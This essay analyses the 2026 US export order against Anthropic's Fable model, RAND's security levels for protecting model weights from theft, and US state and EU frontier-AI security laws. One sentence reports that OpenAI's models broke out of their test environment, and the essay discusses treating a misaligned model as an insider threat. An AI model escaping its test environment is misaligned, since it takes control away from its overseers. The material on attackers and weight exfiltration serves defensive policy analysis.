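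The government might answer that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can use distillation to reproduce some of a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to software. The deemed export rule covers source code, but § 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code (the compiled version that a computer runs), even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the article argues, answering questions should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

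The analogy works well for foreigners inside the United States. It is less direct for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. But exporting object code means sending the program itself, while Anthropic sends its users only answers.

If access did release controlled technology, it would be an export. Mayer Brown warns that companies selling other AI-driven cloud products, particularly tools that find software vulnerabilities, could then face the same treatment as Anthropic.

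### Dangerous answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that the export is the model's answer. If Fable explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may itself be technology, because it is information needed to develop a controlled item. Release would be easy to show, since the user plainly receives the answer.

This theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, which did not specify kinds of answer or the controlled items they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has requested yet is only potentially accessible, which BIS has said is not a release. Most of what people ask Fable for, such as a summary of a contract, has nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein himself thought that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's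 filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

The theory could still matter. A developer whose model gave a customer in China detailed, unpublished instructions for making a controlled item might have exported technology without a licence, even if the developer did not know what the customer was asking.

### What Congress and the courts have done since

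Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers law used for most American sanctions. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency law protects from restriction.

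Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended. Legion could have argued that the dispute was still live because Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. He also did not concede the legal point. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the models, which implies that one had been required before.

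Members of Congress from both parties were uneasy. On 18 June four representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence there was of military intelligence use, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the process in § 4817.

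Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced some of the same questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He also said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be correct for § 744.22, but it does not answer the representatives' question about § 4817.

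Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer to show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global reported that when Kessler was asked what would happen if a developer did not, he replied that the industry was now aware that BIS could restrict a model's distribution. A developer might reasonably conclude that volunteering is safer.

Congress could settle the legal question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a network to reach an item elsewhere that is subject to American jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording would probably cover the use of Fable from abroad, although the sponsors were mainly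 thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is decent evidence of that but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt about existing law. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, where an earlier version had no success either. FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still urging its passage in late June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

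### How the November rule avoids the problem

In November 2026, BIS restricted the renting of chips without waiting for the bill. Its new § 744.24 requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in places such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips across several buildings.

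The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

BIS could do all of this without calling remote access an export. Sending a chip across a border is an export under any definition, and BIS has always been able to license exports according to what the buyer will do with them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

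BIS could use the same method for some hosted models. Copying weights to a server in Frankfurt is already an export, so BIS could require a licence that limits who may use the model there. The method would not work for a model that stays on a server in Virginia, because neither the weights nor the chips leave the country. For that model, BIS would have to rely on the disputed theory from June or wait for Congress to act.

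### What the order did about theft

The June order did almost nothing to prevent theft. It addressed the risk that customers might trick Fable into helping them hack, but a thief who copied the weights would not need to trick it. The classifiers that Anthropic improved run separately from the model, so a thief could run the weights without them. The ban on foreign employees briefly reduced the number of insiders with access, but it excluded people based on citizenship and probably shut out some of those who protect the weights.

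None of the published terms for lifting the order requires better protection of the weights, though the department could have asked for it. Anthropic promised to address "security risks", which could include theft, and offered to help develop a voluntary "security and evaluation standard" for the industry, but the measures it described concern jailbreaks, misuse and testing.

The order was still very expensive for Anthropic, which had to withdraw its newest product three days after launch from a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic has not published the revenue it lost, but this is probably the largest commercial cost that trade secret law, export controls or security standards have yet imposed on a developer. No court or regulator appears to have taken a leading model off the market because its developer protected the weights poorly. A developer that wanted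 to avoid Anthropic's experience would therefore have more reason to spend money on preventing jailbreaks than on protecting its weights from theft.

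## What a security level measures

Many cybersecurity frameworks let each company decide how much protection is enough. In a 2024 report, RAND accepted that this is reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but saw a problem when a breach could also harm the public. It proposed five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

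### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts to build the scale. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others included national security officials, security professionals and specialists in insider threats. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused these classes in RAND's 2026 report on the know-how behind AI models.

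| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | A criminal syndicate or disgruntled employee |
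| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's resources | A year | $10 million | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the few operations a leading state cares about most |

RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, even though an insider may have little money or hacking skill.

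RAND then listed 38 attack methods, which it calls "attack vectors". It included a method if there was public evidence that someone had used it, if several experts said they knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than true averages. RAND disregarded opinions that known attacks had disproved.

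RAND largely used these scores to decide which protections went into which level. If an attack scored 1 for criminals but 3 for an intelligence service's routine operations, the defence against it first appears at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add extra layers of defence in case one failed.

Each score describes a single operation, but an attacker can try again. If a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

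### From SL1 to SL5

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

At SL1, employees log in with a second factor, and the company updates its software fairly often and records who uses sensitive files. Most of this comes with modern cloud services. These measures should stop amateurs, but a competent professional who spent a few weeks on it could still get in.

An SL2 developer keeps its weights only on servers, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and has outsiders review its security. These measures should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. They are not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

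SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's designs for AI data centres. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer also watches for signs that an employee has become a threat. Intelligence services could still get past SL3.

SL4 should stop most routine operations by states, though their highest-priority operations could still succeed. At this level, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Where it is available, confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. The developer's own testers also regularly try to steal the weights.

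SL5 is meant to stop those operations. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production use. Nobody works near the hardware unsupervised, and the developer either makes its own equipment and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5.

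Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer secures its main servers to SL4 but leaves a copy of the weights on an ordinary backup drive, a thief needs to defeat only the drive's protection.

### Turning SL5 into a list of controls

RAND described SL5 in outline. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began to turn that outline into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from frontier developers, data-centre companies and government. The first draft, dated March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, according to the Task Force's online edition.

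The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue leaves some details for each organisation to decide, and the overlay fills in some of them for AI. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. Under the overlay, developers should focus this control on operations involving the weights or their encryption keys, and one of the two people approving a weight operation must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

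The design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks each housed in a single building. Only approved, digitally signed code can run there, so researchers cannot write and test programs on the machines that hold the weights. They run most experiments on a larger network outside the enclaves, which is also cut off from the internet.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. The draft sets no figure, but copying a two-terabyte model would take only hours at one gigabit per second, about six months at one megabit per second, and about five years at 100 kilobits per second. The limit slows a theft even if nobody notices it. However, 100 kilobits per second carries only about 3,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 60 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by summarising results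 inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers out.

That would be unworkable for a popular chatbot, but the draft is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer might get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

The draft covers only the protections that take longest to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its members are now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

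Companies may be unable to solve some of the problems on their own. A company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough. The draft also requires developers to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, although by its own account no known method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

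### Why know-how is harder to guard

A developer may protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods it used to train them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate scale for these "algorithmic insights". They identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) matched to the same five attackers.

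Know-how is harder to protect than model weights partly because it is smaller. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to explain over the phone. A limit on the rate of outbound data that delays the theft of a two-terabyte model for five years would let a page of text through in less than a second.

Many people also need the know-how to do their jobs. Staff can use the weights through a restricted interface, but researchers have to discuss, read and write about their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because they depend mainly on the developer's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and loose talk by former employees.

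The security levels protect know-how mainly through compartmentalisation, which means dividing it up so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the developer sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments and strict rules on foreign travel. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

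Those rules would make work very hard for AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A developer might therefore choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its know-how. That could be sensible if the developer expects thieves to want a model they can use immediately. Stolen know-how is useless to someone without the computing power and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival could use it to improve every model it builds afterward.

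### A goal, a control list or a test

People use the word "standard" to mean a goal, a control list or a test. A goal describes a result, such as preventing a ten-person criminal group from taking the weights. A control list describes what the developer must do, such as encrypting the files and requiring two approvals to move them. In a test, skilled people try to take the weights to see whether they can.

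*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, suggests that security requirements should fall between broad principles and detailed rules. That seems sensible, because a developer given only a broad principle can judge its own success, while detailed rules can become outdated or omit something important.

RAND's security levels are goals. Each comes with a sample list of controls, but RAND describes the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer could reach SL3 with somewhat different measures, or adopt every control on the SL3 list and still be easy to steal from. A company that says it is "at SL3" could therefore mean either that criminals would fail to steal its weights or that it has adopted the listed controls.

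The SL5 Standard is a list of controls, though one of them requires tests of whether data can leave the enclave. The developer chooses how often to run these tests.

More control lists are being developed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and a government framework for AI data centres for a July 2026 workshop. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the same month, examines where current protections for these facilities fall short. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review by the think tank FAI, found that existing standards give too little coverage to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A checkpoint can be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

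The best evidence that a developer has reached a security level would be a failed attack by testers as capable as the attacker in that level's definition. For SL3, that means about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of around $1 million, plus someone with an employee's access. A frontier developer can afford such a test. RAND's SL3 list includes testing by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code.

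An SL4 test is harder to arrange. The developer could pay 100 people for a year, but it couldn't give them a state's power to intercept communications. No company can hire an OC5 attacker. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national security sprint. The plan includes having American military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every three months, with methods that commercial testers cannot use.

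A test attack can reveal a hole in the defences, but if it fails, there may still be a hole that the testers did not find in the time they had. Evidence that depends less on the testers' skill would therefore help at the higher levels. Engineers can measure how much data a hardware limit lets through, and can sometimes prove mathematically that a small component does only what its design allows.

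Someone also has to check that evidence. A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries treats writing requirements, verifying compliance and enforcing the rules as different tasks. The five levels cover only the requirements.

### How far to trust the scale

The scale depends heavily on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2. But some experts thought the SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

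Experts' backgrounds also affect these opinions. In the study of know-how, some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. The intelligence experts may have been drawing on secret cases, which outsiders cannot check. RAND argues that public evidence alone would be misleading because so many state attacks stay secret. That is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't make their estimates precise. I would put more weight on the difference between SL2 and SL3 than on the exact contents of SL5.

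A developer can adopt every listed control and still be insecure. For instance, it might require two approvals for every transfer, but the second person might approve every request without checking it. RAND included testing from SL2 upwards partly for this reason. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) use STPA, an engineering method for analysing how a whole system can fail, to try to connect goals and controls more systematically. They report that accurate results still depend on subject experts.

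A different objection is that SL5 may be unattainable for a model in constant use. A data centre that handles 100,000 conversations at once, at 50 tokens per second each, sends out about 20 megabytes of text per second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could steal a two-terabyte model in about 28 hours. A limit on output low enough to prevent this would also stop the service.

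Confidential computing gives the weights some protection, because they can stay encrypted outside the processor while the model runs. A white paper from Anthropic describes how to build such a service. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

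RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes, more optimistically than the 2024 report, that developers could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models, using proven technology such as links that carry data in only one direction. These facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. SL5 therefore looks achievable for a finished model with few users, but much less so for a public chatbot or a busy research team.

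AI also changes what each attacker can do. In a May 2025 talk in *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Models have improved a great deal since, and VentureBeat reports that attackers can use them to search for weaknesses that once took an experienced team to find.

RAND's definitions can accommodate attackers who use AI, since they compare operations by capability. A hobbyist whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals counts as an OC3 attacker. But SL2 then protects against fewer potential attackers, and its list of controls may no longer stop even the attackers it was written for. A developer could fall below SL2 without weakening any of its defences. Defenders can use AI too, although Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly because they have to test and approve new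 tools first.

A model that attacks from inside is harder to place on the scale. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, there was no human attacker with a budget or a plan. The SL5 Standard treats such a model as a kind of insider. Many of the standard's protections against spies should help, but its first draft has none designed specifically for a misaligned model.

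### What the higher levels cost

Published cost estimates are scarce. Nevo puts the cost of building full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. That figure appears to include the data centres, which a developer would need anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much lower. No comparable public figure seems to exist for SL3 or SL4.

RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Much of that cost is lost productivity, because SL4 and SL5 slow down research. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She also considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign engineers.

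Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work for SL5 needed to happen within one or two years and that the effort was already "about three years late". She guessed that most frontier developers were then between SL2 and SL3. Chip makers need years to add new security features, and an AI developer that waits until a chip's design is finished has to accept whatever protection the chip offers.

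IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, which is impossible for some of them.

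## When a security standard binds a developer

A developer might pay for strong security because it promised to or because a law requires it. Developers' own published frameworks bind them least. An agreement that six companies signed at the White House binds them slightly more, and the laws of three American states and the EU's AI Act are more binding still.

### Promises a developer can rewrite

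Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Some frameworks also cover the security of weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some developers commit to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. These commitments correspond roughly to RAND's SL3 and do not cover foreign intelligence services.

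A promise of this kind does little to bind a company that can rewrite it at any time. Outsiders usually have no right to inspect the company's security unless a contract gives them one. The main legal risk is in making a false claim. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has brought many cases against companies whose data security was worse than advertised, mostly over customers' personal data. A developer that claimed to meet SL3 while hundreds of employees could copy the weights to their laptops would run a similar risk. If it said only that it takes security seriously, the claim would be almost impossible to disprove.

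Outsiders also have little evidence of how well developers protect their weights. Thiergart's 2025 guess that most were between SL2 and SL3 was one well-placed person's opinion. RAND does not certify companies, so a developer that says it has reached a level is usually relying on its own assessment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the plan focuses on independent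 audits and "robust internal controls".

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies have now accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

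None of these commitments mentions weights or theft. A company could reasonably count the protection of its weights as a technical safety control, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards. But each company writes its own roadmap and minimum standards, so it could leave weight security out of both and still meet every deadline.

The auditors may make little difference. As Stan points out, the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor that checks a company against the company's own standards also has no reason to look at weight security if those standards don't cover it. Amazon and Microsoft, which run other developers' models in their data centres, are not among the six signatories.

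A separate federal programme, the voluntary testing of unreleased models under the executive order of 2 June, comes closer to a security standard for weights. The administration discussed a framework for these tests with several companies in August but did not publish it. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Two days later, Fortune (2026) described some of the reported terms, under which submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access records during the 30-day review, and even the developer's own employees would have limited access.

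Those conditions sound much stricter than anything in the accord's published deadlines, but they apply only to developers that volunteer, and apparently only while the review lasts. A thief who could not get the weights during that month could try again afterwards.

### Four laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits.

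The state laws cover "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the developer has no office there. Only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

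The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a framework describing how the developer secures unreleased weights | Very similar to California's | Same as California's | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
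| Developers with that duty | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Very similar to California's | Same as California's | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Must the developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if it signed the Code of Practice; otherwise doubtful |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five days for a serious security breach, under the Code |
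| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

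Larch, the invented American model that took 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train, would be above both thresholds. Aspen, the efficient one that took 7.2 × 10^24, would be below both, although the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold if it is capable enough. The state laws do not allow this. They count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but Aspen's developer would have to use about thirteen times the original computation on further training to exceed the state threshold.

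### What the state laws require

The engrossed version (the text before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders as well as outsiders. California's law contains the same item.

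The developer therefore has to describe its security practices and follow them, but it decides what they are. Suppose one developer's framework requires only a password and a second login check for anyone who uses the weights. If its staff always follow that rule, the developer seems to comply, even though a competent professional hacker could probably get in. If another developer promises to stop routine operations by foreign intelligence services but installs only enough protection to stop criminals, it has violated its framework and could owe a penalty, although its weights are much safer than the first developer's.

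This gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. A company's lawyers might well replace "we will meet SL4 by 2028" with "we will take appropriate measures".

An attorney general could argue that the laws require more than this, because practices "to secure" weights should at least be capable of securing them. A framework must also cover how the developer reduces catastrophic risks. In Illinois, those include the risk that "storage" of a model could materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Careless storage of a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon might well pose such a risk. The argument is reasonable, but the developer would reply that the law only requires it to describe its approach.

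The meaning of "unreleased" may also be disputed. The sensible reading is that the weights of a closed model on sale are still unreleased, because customers never receive them. But the Illinois bill also requires developers to publish "the release date of the frontier model", which normally means the date customers could first use it. A developer might argue that its duty to describe weight security ends on that date. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the most widely used models unprotected.

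A developer can also change its framework, but the Illinois bill requires it to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer could therefore lower its security and tell the public a month later, provided that the new framework is accurate.

Illinois's frontier AI safety bill does not require developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft, although Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that it will from 1 January 2027. The bill's framework duty starts in January 2028, a date confirmed by Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2027, large developers must, among other things, file a disclosure statement with the state, but the form asks about owners, addresses and contacts, not security.

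No state law requires a developer to meet RAND's levels. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so the framework would have to address an official standard based on SL3. The developer could still say that it had decided not to adopt that standard. Customers and investors might then ask why, which is probably the most a disclosure law can achieve here.

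Legislators have considered stricter rules. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity that took account of advanced persistent threats, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk from sophisticated attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble the law California had since enacted.

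Advocates of stronger regulation consider this too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to develop formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. It also warns that SB 53 could become outdated, because an agency can recommend changes to its definitions but only the legislature can make them.

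The Californian approach has some merit, because state legislators know little about protecting weights from spies, and a list of controls written into a statute in 2025 might already seem outdated. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare developers, though less so on security, because the laws let a developer redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity or reveal its trade secrets. Some redaction is necessary, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief, but readers may learn little from what is left.

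Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. For weights, Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate, because a developer can use the same security section of its framework in California and Illinois, and probably in New York.

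### What an Illinois auditor would check

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

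The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. This should catch a developer that promised encryption and never installed it, but it might not catch one that kept its promises if the promised protections were too weak to stop anybody. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the bill does not require the auditor to have expertise in computer security or to try to steal the weights as a test.

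The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access, but the bill lets the developer redact the officials' copy on the same grounds as the public one. The passages about weight security are among those a developer would have most reason to redact, so the officials who enforce the framework might not see them.

Employees provide another check. Under the Illinois bill, a developer may not punish employees for telling the authorities that it has violated the law, if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would often protect a security engineer who knows that the company ignores its own rules on weights, and who would know much more than an auditor who visits once a year.

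Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, as Latham & Watkins note. A theft does not in itself violate the Act, so a developer that followed its framework would owe the state no penalty if a foreign intelligence service took the weights.

### The European duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The Act is the only one of the four laws that clearly makes good security a legal duty, so a developer in Europe with bad security cannot comply just by describing it accurately. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanations that help courts interpret it, mentions theft and securing weights.

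The word "adequate" doesn't specify which attackers a developer has to stop. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides part of the answer. Independent experts wrote it in working groups, including those led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts compliance with it as a way to show compliance with the Act, and developers that don't sign have to show their compliance another way.

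A signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, such as criminals; insiders, such as employees; and any other attackers the signatory expects. The minimum is therefore close to SL3. A developer of one of the world's most capable models could hardly claim that it does not expect attacks by states, but the Code does not specify whether the developer must stop routine state operations like those in SL4 or the far more expensive ones in SL5.

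The third draft of the Code specified RAND's SL3 or the equivalent, but the final version names no RAND level. This gives developers more freedom, but the Commission cannot simply compare a developer's security with a published scale.

The Code also lists controls. Signatories encrypt weight files, keep a register of every place they store them, review access at least every six months, and screen staff who could reach the weights. They use outside reviewers and simulated attacks to look for weaknesses. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code combines a goal, a list of controls and tests, whereas the state laws let the developer choose among them.

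Under the Code, signatories also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so European officials can read the security section even if a developer withholds it from officials in Illinois.

The European duty has gaps as well. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a better one, much as the American export rule on weights once did. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market. It probably doesn't cover a model that an American developer trains and uses only in its own offices, even though that may be the model a foreign state most wants. The state laws are broader in this respect because they refer expressly to unreleased weights.

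The Act still binds a developer that refuses to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all. Meta must still provide adequate security for any covered model it offers in Europe, but it has less guidance on what the Commission will accept.

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a developer to fix its security. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. Such a restriction or removal would resemble what happened to Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, except that the reason could be poor protection of the weights.

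### When a developer must report a theft

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Goodwin, 2025). Its definition begins with unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). But such an incident counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and Illinois uses the same words.

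The restriction was deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The original RAISE Act would have required a report if a theft of weights showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt, but the rewritten Act probably follows California.

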